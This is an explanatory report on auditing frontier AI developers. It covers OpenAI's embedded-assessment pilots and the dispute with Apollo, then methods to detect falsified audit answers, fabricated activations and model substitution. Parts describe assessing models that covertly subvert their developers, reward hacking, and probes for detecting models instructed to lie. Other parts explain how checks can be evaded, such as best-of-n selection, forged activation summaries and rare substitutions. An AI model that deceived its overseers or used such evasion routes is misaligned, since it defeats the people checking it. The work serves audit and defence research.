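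In September 2026, after details of the breach became public, several companies promised that kind of access. Anthropic pledged to give employee-level access to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the developer's offices and systems. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. OpenAI soon published its own terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they consist of four areas to assess and seven principles for assessors to follow.

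Under a White House accord, companies have until December 31, 2026 to hire auditors. Hiring an auditor is a much weaker commitment than giving one an employee's access, and a company could meet the deadline by hiring one for a very narrow audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that OpenAI's pilots fulfil the accord but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

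### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test models and oversight systems, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

| Assessor | Subject | Announced access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and some researchers | Six people for four months; restrictions on contact with staff |
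| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | First phase covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task) | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; raw chains of thought; selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
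| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The pilots don't fit into one Access Level. Transluce will see internal transcripts, which belong to AL3, but the model access it describes is closer to AL1. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire's work on model internals goes further, but its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. An auditor would want similar access for work meant mainly for people outside the company.

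Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce's staff can ask for more access at any time, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is separate from management but is still part of the organisation under assessment. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

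Transluce has kept some important protections. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions. Reporting this helps when a developer is selective about what it shares, because its refusals become public. Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

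Many safety researchers complained about limited access across the whole programme. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

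That rule weakens one of the few checks on whether the developer's list of artifacts is complete. Auditors can formally request only what they already know to ask for, but in conversation an engineer can mention a model or a test they had never heard of. An employee with bad news is also less likely to share it if the company will find out.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These pilots do go beyond testing a finished model through an API, and a limited trial is a reasonable way to start a new arrangement, but the pilots do not provide the employee-like access that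 Altman pledged.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

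OpenAI rejects this account. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

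Both accounts could be partly true if "initial" meant that OpenAI planned to start small and expand later. But the first stage described in the announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, already included multiple models and checkpoints, along with monitoring systems and evaluation results. If Meinke's description is accurate, the offer is narrower than that. Chen disputes the description, but in his quoted remarks he doesn't specify what OpenAI intended to provide instead.

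The scope of access matters because Apollo set out to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence from one part of one model's training could disprove the first claim but not establish it, and would reveal little or nothing about models' behaviour during internal use. With access that narrow, Apollo could truthfully report that it had found no subversion, and a careless reader could take this as support for all four claims.

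As of December 5, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating, so it is too early to call the pilot a failure. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo could make its complaint public partly because of that agreement. Without one, an auditor who disagreed with the scope of the work might have to either keep quiet or leave.

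### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about granting access. The most serious risk is probably theft of the weights. Someone with a copy could run the model without filters and train away its refusals. Even without a copy, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to prepare a cyberattack.

Even limited access to a model can reveal trade secrets. A language model calculates its token scores as $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the final list of activations and $W$ is a fixed table of weights. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while $h$ has only several thousand numbers, so every score list lies in a space with no more dimensions than $h$ has. Someone who collects enough full score lists can count those dimensions and learn the model's width, which is the length of $h$. Charnock and colleagues cite this kind of attack as a risk of grey-box access,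 and warn that activations and gradients might let someone recover parts of the model or even its weights. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Privacy is mainly a concern with internal messages and with logs, which can contain users' conversations. Supervising an audit also takes staff time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and presents them as a way to confirm or supplement a company's own work. That wording largely lets companies decide when an assessment is appropriate.

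Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can probably deal with most of these problems. An API can offer some white-box tools without releasing the weights. For more sensitive material, evaluators can work on site, with background checks and temporary accounts limited to what their task requires. Confidentiality agreements and file-access logs discourage leaks. A common standard for evaluations and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden on staff. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has proposed a framework for managing the risks of outside access. Sealed hardware may eventually protect both sides' secrets.

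But some of these safeguards make the evidence less reliable. If the auditor works on the developer's devices, as Transluce will, the developer controls the machine that produces the results. If the developer records every file the auditor opens, it can learn what the auditor is likely to examine next and prepare, much as Meta learned which searches Japanese regulators were making. A separate security team, or a third party acceptable to both sides, could hold those records and release them to the developer only after a suspected leak.

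Security is a good reason to keep the weights on the company's premises, but not a good reason to let the company choose every checkpoint. Nor is it a strong reason to restrict conversations with staff when the auditors have already passed background checks and signed confidentiality agreements. Slack is harder because it mixes relevant discussions with personal messages and unrelated secrets. A compromise would be to let the auditor search the channels used by the relevant teams. For user logs, the auditor could draw a random sample, and the developer could then remove personal details and mark each removal. If the developer cleaned the logs first, the auditor could not tell what was missing.

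### Terms to settle before the audit

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which lists minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, is a useful starting point for a contract. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the developer's good faith should get written answers to at least these questions:

- Which models are in scope, and who picks the checkpoint? The auditor should choose from a signed list that includes internal-only models and earlier checkpoints, and should get a hash of each chosen version before testing starts.
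- Who runs the code, and on whose machine? If the developer does, the contract should let the auditor repeat a sample of the work on a computer that the developer does not control.
- May the auditor also test the public product through ordinary accounts, without telling the company when or from where?
- Which training data and logs can the auditor see, and who draws the samples?
- Does the auditor get every kind of access that the company's own evaluators had? If not, the company should give its reasons in writing.
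- When does the clock start? It should start when the access actually works, and the auditor should get more time if the company changes the model partway through.
- Can the auditor speak to any employee in private, and can employees approach the auditor without the company finding out?
- On what grounds can the company reject a member of the audit team?
- Who decides on further requests, how quickly, and who hears an appeal? A missed deadline should count as a refusal.
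- May the auditor publish a list of refusals and explain how they affected the conclusions?
- Who can see the auditor's queries and the record of files they opened?
- Who pays, and does any payment depend on the result or on future work?
- Who can end the audit early, and may the auditor announce that it has ended and why?

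## Testing through an interface the developer runs

An auditor without a copy of the weights gets every answer, token probability and activation through the developer's software, which could alter any of them. Researchers understand this problem best for yes-or-no classifiers, because they can count how many answers a cheating developer must change.

### Two changed answers and fifty canaries

Suppose a lender's model approves 122 of 200 applicants in one group and 100 of 200 in another. The approval rates are 61% and 50%, so the lender fails a fairness audit that tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points. If the lender changes two of the 122 approvals to refusals before replying to the auditor, the higher rate drops to 60% and the lender passes. This is easier when the groups are uneven. With 360 applicants in one group and 40 in the other, changing one decision in the smaller group moves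 the gap by 2.5 points.

The auditor can respond by planting canary queries, whose true answers they already know. Say the audit has $n$ questions, the provider changes $m$ of the answers, and $k$ of the questions are canaries. Each canary then has a chance of $m/n$ of being among the changed ones. The provider may recognise some canaries and leave them alone, so Godinot and colleagues multiply that chance by $q$, the probability that a canary passes for an ordinary question. The auditor catches the provider if at least one canary comes back changed, which happens with probability

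$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

If the provider changes two of 400 answers, 50 perfectly disguised canaries ($q = 1$) have a $1 - 0.995^{50}$, or about 22%, chance of catching a change. The chance falls to 18% with $q = 0.8$, and to below 3% with only five canaries. By the same formula, a 95% chance would require 598 canaries, more than the audit has questions. The formula overestimates the number needed because it treats the canaries as independent draws. An exact count for 400 distinct questions gives 311, but an auditor who already knew that many of the answers would have little need for the provider. Canaries are much better at catching larger falsifications. Hiding an excess of ten points takes 20 changes, and 50 canaries would catch that 92% of the time.

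Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the true answers from crowdworkers or from the provider's public interface. The public interface is more useful because it returns the answers customers get, so any difference from the answers given to the auditor is suspicious. Crowdworkers supply the correct answers, which even an honest provider's model may get wrong. The models' accuracy on the three datasets in the experiments ranged from 66% to 95%, so a single mismatch with a crowdworker's label would prove very little.

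*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) allows for such honest errors. The auditor holds a labelled dataset and becomes suspicious only if the provider's error rate on it exceeds a threshold. The paper proves that this test fails if the provider knows the labels and the threshold, because the provider can then choose answers that are fair and accurate enough to pass. Questions from a public benchmark therefore make poor canaries, since the provider can look up their labels.

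Keeping the dataset private helps, but often not enough. In tests on employment records and celebrity photographs, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points without crossing the auditor's threshold. When the auditor's budget grew from 100 questions to 5,000, the gap a provider could hide shrank towards zero for one easy task, recognising whether a person was smiling. On the other tasks, providers could still hide some of the gap because honest models made so many mistakes that the auditor had to set a loose threshold.

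### Hiding which questions count

A provider can get away with two well-chosen changes because it sees exactly which 400 answers the auditor will score. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that conceals this:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 cases, that resembles the people the system serves.
2. The provider runs its model on every case, arranges the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table as a commitment.
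3. The auditor secretly draws 400 cases at random, adds a few canaries, and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a way of reading a database entry without revealing which one.
4. The auditor computes the gap from the fetched answers and checks the canaries.

To retrieve a column of the table, the auditor encrypts a list of zeros with a single 1 at that column's position and sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies the table by the list, which picks out the chosen column. The encryption allows the provider to do this without decrypting anything, so it never learns where the 1 was. It returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read.

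A provider that doesn't know which cases count has to improve its answers across the whole candidate set. It also has to allow for bad luck, because the auditor's random draw may show a larger gap than the full set does. Let $d_C$ be the true gap in the candidate set, $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, and $N_{\min}$ and $n_{\min}$ the sizes of the smaller group in the candidate set and in the draw. The main theorem states that the provider passes with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if it makes

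$$\left(|d_C| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}$$

well-chosen changes. With 2,000 candidates and 400 draws, both split evenly, and an excess of one point, a provider that wants a 95% chance of passing would make 220 changes instead of two.

Godinot and colleagues present this as a lower bound on the provider's effort, but the theorem only shows that this many changes are enough, and fewer may be sufficient. If about half of each group gets a favourable decision and the tolerance is ten points, a normal approximation gives roughly 84 changes for a 95% chance. An auditor with fifty perfect canaries would still catch that provider 88% of the time.

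A provider willing to risk failing needs fewer changes. Ten changes bring the gap in the candidate set down to the tolerance and give the provider an even chance of passing. Ten out of 2,000 is the same share as two out of 400, so the canaries would again catch the provider only 22% of the time. A provider that changed nothing would pass about 41% of the time, because a draw of 400 is too small to measure a one-point excess reliably. The protocol therefore works mainly against providers that want to be sure of passing, and an auditor who also wants to stop those willing to take the risk needs a larger draw.

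The published experiments use data on credit default, re-arrest and hate speech, and simulate a provider that hides half of its gap in an ordinary audit. For race in the re-arrest data, hiding the questions raised the chance of detection with 50 canaries from 68% to 90%. For language in the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. In all seven settings, the provider had to change about twice as large a share of its answers as in the ordinary audit. Much of that increase comes from the set-up. The tolerances were smaller than the theorem's allowance for bad luck, so the provider erased its whole gap under the new protocol instead of half.

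The retrieval itself takes little time and data. One lookup in a 128-kibibyte table, which has room for about a million yes/no answers, takes around a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of traffic. A lookup in an 8-gibibyte table takes 3.6 seconds and 2.4 mebibytes. These figures exclude the initial set-up. The provider must also run its model on 2,000 cases instead of 400, which for a large model would probably take more computation than the cryptography.

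The provider still knows the candidate set and can tune its answers across all of it. A stronger design would run a committed model on encrypted questions that the provider never sees, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for now. Hiding the questions also doesn't stop the provider from changing the model after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a platform that shows the auditor a fair model and then switches to a more accurate but less fair one.

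### When the answers are free text

The theorem covers yes/no answers. Godinot and colleagues expect it to extend to other measures if there is a bound on how much a single answer can change the result. An auditor could meet that condition for a chat model by having a judge score each answer between 0 and 1. Storage wouldn't be a problem, since 2,000 answers of three kilobytes each take up only six megabytes.

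The canaries are harder to replace. A chat model usually picks its tokens at random, so the auditor has no single correct answer to compare a response with. In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that even two honest providers running the same model may return different text, because of random sampling and differences in software and hardware. They also tested whether the text reveals which model wrote it. A classifier trained on answers to 90,000 prompts to distinguish a 13-billion-parameter Llama model from six smaller ones rejected 36% of the genuine answers and accepted 59% of the smaller models' answers. A better classifier might do better, but *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes several money-saving substitutions as undetectable from the visible text alone if the provider makes them rarely enough.

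A developer can also cheat by altering text answers slightly. In the neutrality test, $\theta$ measures how much more favourably a model treats its own company than others. Suppose the auditor collects 200 answers about the company. To lower $\theta$ by 0.01, the developer could make four of them less flattering by half the scale, which a careful reader might notice. It could instead make all 200 less flattering by 0.01 each, which no reader would notice, and counting changed answers doesn't help against such small changes.

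A developer can distort test results by generating several answers to each prompt and sending the auditor the best one, without editing any of them. Suppose a model gives an objectionable answer 30% of the time, and the developer picks the best of five independent attempts. The auditor will then see an objectionable answer only when all five are objectionable, which happens about 0.24% of the time.

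The auditor can still mix in questions with fixed answers, such as multiple choice, but these may look so different from the rest that the developer spots them, which lowers $q$. *DiFR* (2025) reports that over 98% of tokens match when a verifier repeats a run, so replaying runs on a trusted copy of the model would expose many edits. However, this requires the weights.

An auditor can also test how two answers relate to each other. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) uses this approach to detect providers that make a model write more so that they can charge for more tokens. The auditor sends 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a probe that normally affects the length of the answer. If the provider is already inflating the answers, the probe has less effect. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, and additional questions make it easier to catch a provider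 that inflates only some of its replies. But the test was designed for one kind of manipulation, which has a predictable effect on length. If a developer made answers about itself slightly less flattering, their length would not change in this way.

### What each layer reveals

An interface can return more than the final answer. Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing a model's internals and compared this with the gain from asking more questions or using a larger probe. They ran three experiments, each with a different audit task.

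In one experiment, the auditor estimated the fairness gap of 1,650 small classifiers whose answers were all genuine. With reasonably large probes, asking 100 questions instead of 4 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing the internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. That makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

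The manipulation experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, each trained on its own artificial data. Each had five inputs, three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and 865 parameters in total. When the simulated developer lied about a question, it returned the model's genuine response to a different question, including the activations. It chose a question that resembled the original and that the model answered the opposite way with similar confidence. An earlier version did not match confidence, so the substitutes sat close to the model's decision boundary, and the raw score alone was enough to detect almost every lie.

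Goyal and colleagues trained probes on about 1,050 of the classifiers and tested the probes on 240 others, using questions not used in training. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the auditor sees | Average gain in AUROC |
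|---|---|
| Yes/no prediction only | none (about 0.50) |
| Also the raw score behind the prediction | 0.08 |
| Also the last hidden layer | 0.06 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | almost none |
| Also the first hidden layer | 0.05 |

When the auditor could see only the model's predictions, neither more questions nor a larger probe helped. A "yes" doesn't show which question produced it, and an auditor would have to know the model already to see that the answer was wrong. When the auditor could see some internals, more questions helped, up to about 100 per model. The first hidden layer is closest to the input and plausibly preserves information about the question that later layers have lost.

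Even with every layer, the probes' average AUROC was only about 0.69, so the typical probe was far from reliable. That average includes very small probes and very small samples, and the best runs did better. The probe judged each response separately. An auditor who compared many responses from one model might catch more lies, because the first layer applies the same weights to every input and a mismatched response should stand out. Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

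### Lie detectors that fail on new lies

The remaining experiment used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The probes had to detect whether the model itself was lying. The data came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. The models had judged simple statements true or false, under hidden instructions to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

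With the reply text alone and 3,000 examples, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the average by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that layer and 100 examples did slightly better (0.92) than one with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers (0.90). With all available layers and 3,000 examples, the average reached 0.99.

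Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on other kinds of lies, and the average fell to 0.67. The table shows the results with full access and 3,000 training examples. A dash means the collection had no suitable data.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing a dangerous answer | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Same test, only replies that deny knowledge | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
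| Picks a wrong option on a dangerous question | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Misdescribes its own character | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

The probes did best on lies about character, some of which also came from instructions to lie. This suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model is following such an instruction, which is of little use to an auditor testing a model that wasn't told to lie. Qwen's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 when every reply was a denial, so much of the higher score probably came from distinguishing "I don't know" from "Yes".

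Increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 whenever the probe had access to hidden layers. On questions with a wrong option, Llama and Mistral probes did better with token probabilities than with full access. An auditor who reports an AUROC of 0.99 should therefore say which lies the probe was trained on, and should keep at least one kind of lie out of the training data for testing. Even that test would be easier than an auditing game, in which one team deliberately hides a behaviour for another to find.

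### Fabricated activations

These experiments did not test a developer who tries to fake activations, which is the case an auditor without weights should worry about most. The manipulation experiment used real activations from the wrong question. In the lie-detection experiment, Goyal and colleagues ran the four open models themselves, so nobody had a chance to tamper with the numbers. They argue that faking many layers of activations is harder than flipping an answer, which is reasonable, but they did not test it. They also did not test the detection of false responses on a large language model.

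Such deception may be easier with a language model than the argument suggests. Software can run a model over any text, including text that the model did not write, and record genuine activations for every token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that matching activations therefore show only that the text is consistent with a run of the model, because the provider could have produced the text in some other way and computed the activations afterwards. Token probabilities might still expose a clumsy edit, because the model would assign the inserted words a low probability, but they would not reveal that a developer had sent the best of several genuine answers.

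Sun and colleagues ran the closest test of forged internals on language models. They wanted to catch providers that charge for a large open model but run a small one. In their scheme, the provider must return a compressed summary of the last layer with each answer, and the user checks whether that summary predicts certain features of the question. When the checking rule was public, forged summaries passed 99.9% of the time, even though the forger had run no language model.

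Adding a secret that only the user knew made the check much stronger. It then accepted fewer than 3% of summaries from smaller models and rejected fewer than 5% of honest ones. But a provider can learn to imitate the right summaries from examples. For the two models with published thresholds, forgeries began to pass about half the time after 400 to 800 examples under one secret, so the secret has to change regularly. The check would also be harder to use on a closed model, because someone must first train it on activations known to come from the right model. And the scheme is designed to catch providers that want to save money, whereas a developer trying to pass a safety audit can afford to run the full model as well.

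Requesting activations also produces a lot of data. *TOPLOC* (2025) puts the last layer alone at 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens to a 70-billion-parameter model. For an audit of 400 such queries, the last layer would take up a manageable 27 gigabytes or so, but all 80 layers would take up about two terabytes. The auditor could instead have the developer commit to all the activations when it gives each answer, then request a few layers chosen at random. A developer that fabricates activations would have to make every layer consistent before knowing which ones the auditor will inspect.

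Checking that a model's answers and activations agree would not expose a developer that runs a better-behaved model for the auditor. That model's answers and activations would come from one real computation, so they would agree in every layer. To catch the substitution, the auditor has to compare the inspected model with the one customers use.

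## Checking that the inspected model is the deployed one

To find out whether customers get the model that the auditor inspected, the auditor can take answers that customers received and check whether the inspected model would have written them. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer commits to the exact weights, hidden instructions and serving settings before it learns what the tests are.
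2. The auditor loads the committed files onto a machine that the auditor controls, and computes all activations there.
3. The auditor draws a random sample of live traffic.
4. The auditor replays each sampled answer on the committed copy and compares the results.

### Committing to more than the weights

The developer must commit to a model before it learns the tests, because otherwise it could retrain the model to pass them and commit to the retrained version. For a file as large as a model, a Merkle tree is convenient. The developer cuts the file into pieces, hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in groups until a single root hash remains, and publishes that root. To prove later that one piece belongs to the file, it supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root. With a million pieces and groups of two, that is 20 hashes, so an auditor can check one layer without receiving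 the rest of the model. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, caution that commitment checks do not establish provenance, so a matching root does not show which file serves customers.

A commitment to the weights alone is too narrow, because a hash of the weights still matches when the rest of the product changes. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three changes to the product around the model, while the weights stayed the same.

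The commitment should therefore also cover the hidden instructions, the templates that format a conversation, the sampling settings, the number format, and the rules for filters and routing. The scheme in *FlashProve-Next* requires the provider to build hidden instructions and reasoning-effort settings from committed templates, so it can't secretly rewrite them to shorten the model's reasoning. Whenever the developer changes a setting, it has to publish a new dated commitment, and the auditor has to check each answer against the commitment in force when the customer received it.

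### Sampling live traffic

The auditor's machine can be kept in the developer's building, so that the weights never leave, as long as the developer can't alter the software or the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a similar arrangement to catch intruders who smuggle a model's weights out inside its answers. A separate server, with its own hardware and software, replays the answers. Replaying an answer is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, because a machine can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

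The sample has to come from the developer's log, since only the developer sees all the traffic. To keep the developer from altering the selected answers, the auditor can have it publish a root hash of each hour's requests and answers before drawing the sample. The project behind *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a language model trained with the help of computers outside the project's control, also made its checks unpredictable. Contributors didn't know which of their batches would be checked, and faced a penalty if a batch failed.

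The log may also be incomplete. The auditor can test for this by asking questions through ordinary accounts and checking that the log contains each question and the answer the account received.

### Why honest replays differ

An exact match would be the simplest test, but an honest developer would often fail it. Computers round numbers after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. The order depends on the chip, the software and the batch, meaning the other requests the server is processing at the same time. In models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, the rest of the batch can also affect which subnetworks a token reaches. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software,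 always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

Random sampling adds far more variation, but the software generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. In one common method, it uses the seed to draw a noise value $g_i$ for each token $i$, and picks the token with the highest $z_i + T g_i$, where $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ the temperature. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate the noise. If the committed copy would have picked token $a$ and the customer received token $c$, the discrepancy is

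$$\delta = (z_a + T g_a) - (z_c + T g_c).$$

The value of $\delta$ is zero when the tokens match, as nearly all do in an honest replay. It is usually small when rounding has changed which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and can be large when a different model generated the answer. The auditor caps extreme values, averages $\delta$ over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

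To set the tolerance, the auditor runs the genuine model on the kinds of chip and software the developer may use, then chooses a threshold that only, say, 1% of honest batches exceed. Which set-ups count as honest is partly a choice. One widely used software library made a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters diverge about as much as a real reduction in precision did, so *DiFR* left that library out of its main comparison.

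TOPLOC compares activations instead of tokens. Every 32 tokens, the provider compresses and saves the 128 largest values in the last layer, because rounding disturbs the largest values least. The auditor recomputes them and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude), or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the provider had added an undisclosed instruction, such as one to always praise tacos, and at least 125 when another model had written the answer.

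### What the two methods catch

*DiFR* tests both the token comparison and a version that uses compressed activations. The table gives AUROC scores for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| What the provider changed | Tokens only | Compressed activations |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 0.999 after 300 tokens | 0.9997 after 2 tokens |
| 8-bit storage of attention data from earlier tokens | 0.998 after 3,000 tokens | 0.998 after 8 tokens |
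| A different seed | 0.9999 after 100 tokens | does not check sampling |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.77 after 10,000 tokens | does not check sampling |

The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from two kinds of chip, which widened the tolerance. When the auditor and provider used the same kind of chip, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

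The token comparison adds no data to an answer. TOPLOC adds about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes for the full last-layer activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At that size, fingerprints for a million answers of 500 tokens would take up about 4 gigabytes. The compressed activations in *DiFR* need 25 to 75% less space than TOPLOC's fingerprints for the same accuracy.

TOPLOC made no errors in its own main tests, which covered four models, three added instructions, and 16-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones. But it could barely tell 8-bit numbers from 16-bit ones, and small prompt changes or slight retraining are much harder to detect. This is a serious gap for a safety audit because a developer that wants to pass might serve a lightly retrained version of the inspected model. The two versions would probably give nearly the same answers to most questions but should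 differ more on those the retraining was meant to affect, so the auditor needs to replay answers to those questions.

Auditors can compare tokens without a seed if they set the temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most likely token every time. *DiFR* reports such a check of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Two companies' outputs were close to those of the model they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which changes the configuration without necessarily making the model worse. A dishonest provider could also pass the check by serving the right model only at temperature zero, a setting most products don't use.

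### Fingerprints made after the fact

A developer can compute genuine activations for text that the model did not write, so *DiFR* describes matching fingerprints as proof only of "reconstructability". Computing activations this way is a poor way to save money, because the provider still has to run the expensive model. But *TOPLOC* acknowledges that a provider could have a small model write the answer and run the large one only for the faster parallel pass that computes the activations.

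Checking the sampling as well closes much of this gap, and *INTELLECT-2* includes a separate check for it. A fixed seed almost completely determines which tokens the committed model outputs, so a rewritten sentence would produce a run of large discrepancies. But the developer must not choose the seed, because it could try a hundred and keep the most flattering answer. The customer's software could supply the seed, or the developer could derive it by a fixed rule from the request's number in the log and a secret it committed to earlier.

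### Testing from customer accounts

If the developer won't share logs, activations or seeds, the auditor is left with the text that customers see. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for an auditor who has the weights but gets only text from the deployed model. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The surprisal $s_t$ of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With $H_t$ as the surprisal to expect at that point and $\sigma_t^2$ as its variance, the answer's score is

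$$u = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

An honest provider may use an unusual temperature or add its own instructions, which tends to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more of these than an honest provider's settings would produce, another model probably wrote some of them.

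An audit of 200 questions cost less than 16 cents in fees. The false alarm rate was below 7% for each of 26 honest services. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *API-TAIL* compared the test with two older ones in some short-answer settings. The older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected the substitution there.

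One of the failures is worrying for audits of developers because it involved an earlier release, one of the easiest substitutes for a developer to use. With longer answers and ordinary settings, the test never detected the substitution when 10% of the answers came from the previous Qwen release, running on the Qwen developer's own platform. When 25% did, the test detected it only 7% of the time.

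An auditor without the weights can still compare the interface provided for the audit with the one customers use. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) shows that one-word answers reveal a lot about which model gave them. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often. Bruckner put ten such requests in four languages to 165 models, for about $34 in total, and measured how much the distributions of answers differed.

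With all 40 combinations of request and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning the test can be set to reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 questions, the rate was 10.6%. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 services run the wrong model. The full test would flag about 46 of them along with 69 that run the right one, so a flag is only a reason to investigate. Substitution may be more common than 5%. Bruckner cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights, though some of those differences may have had innocent causes.

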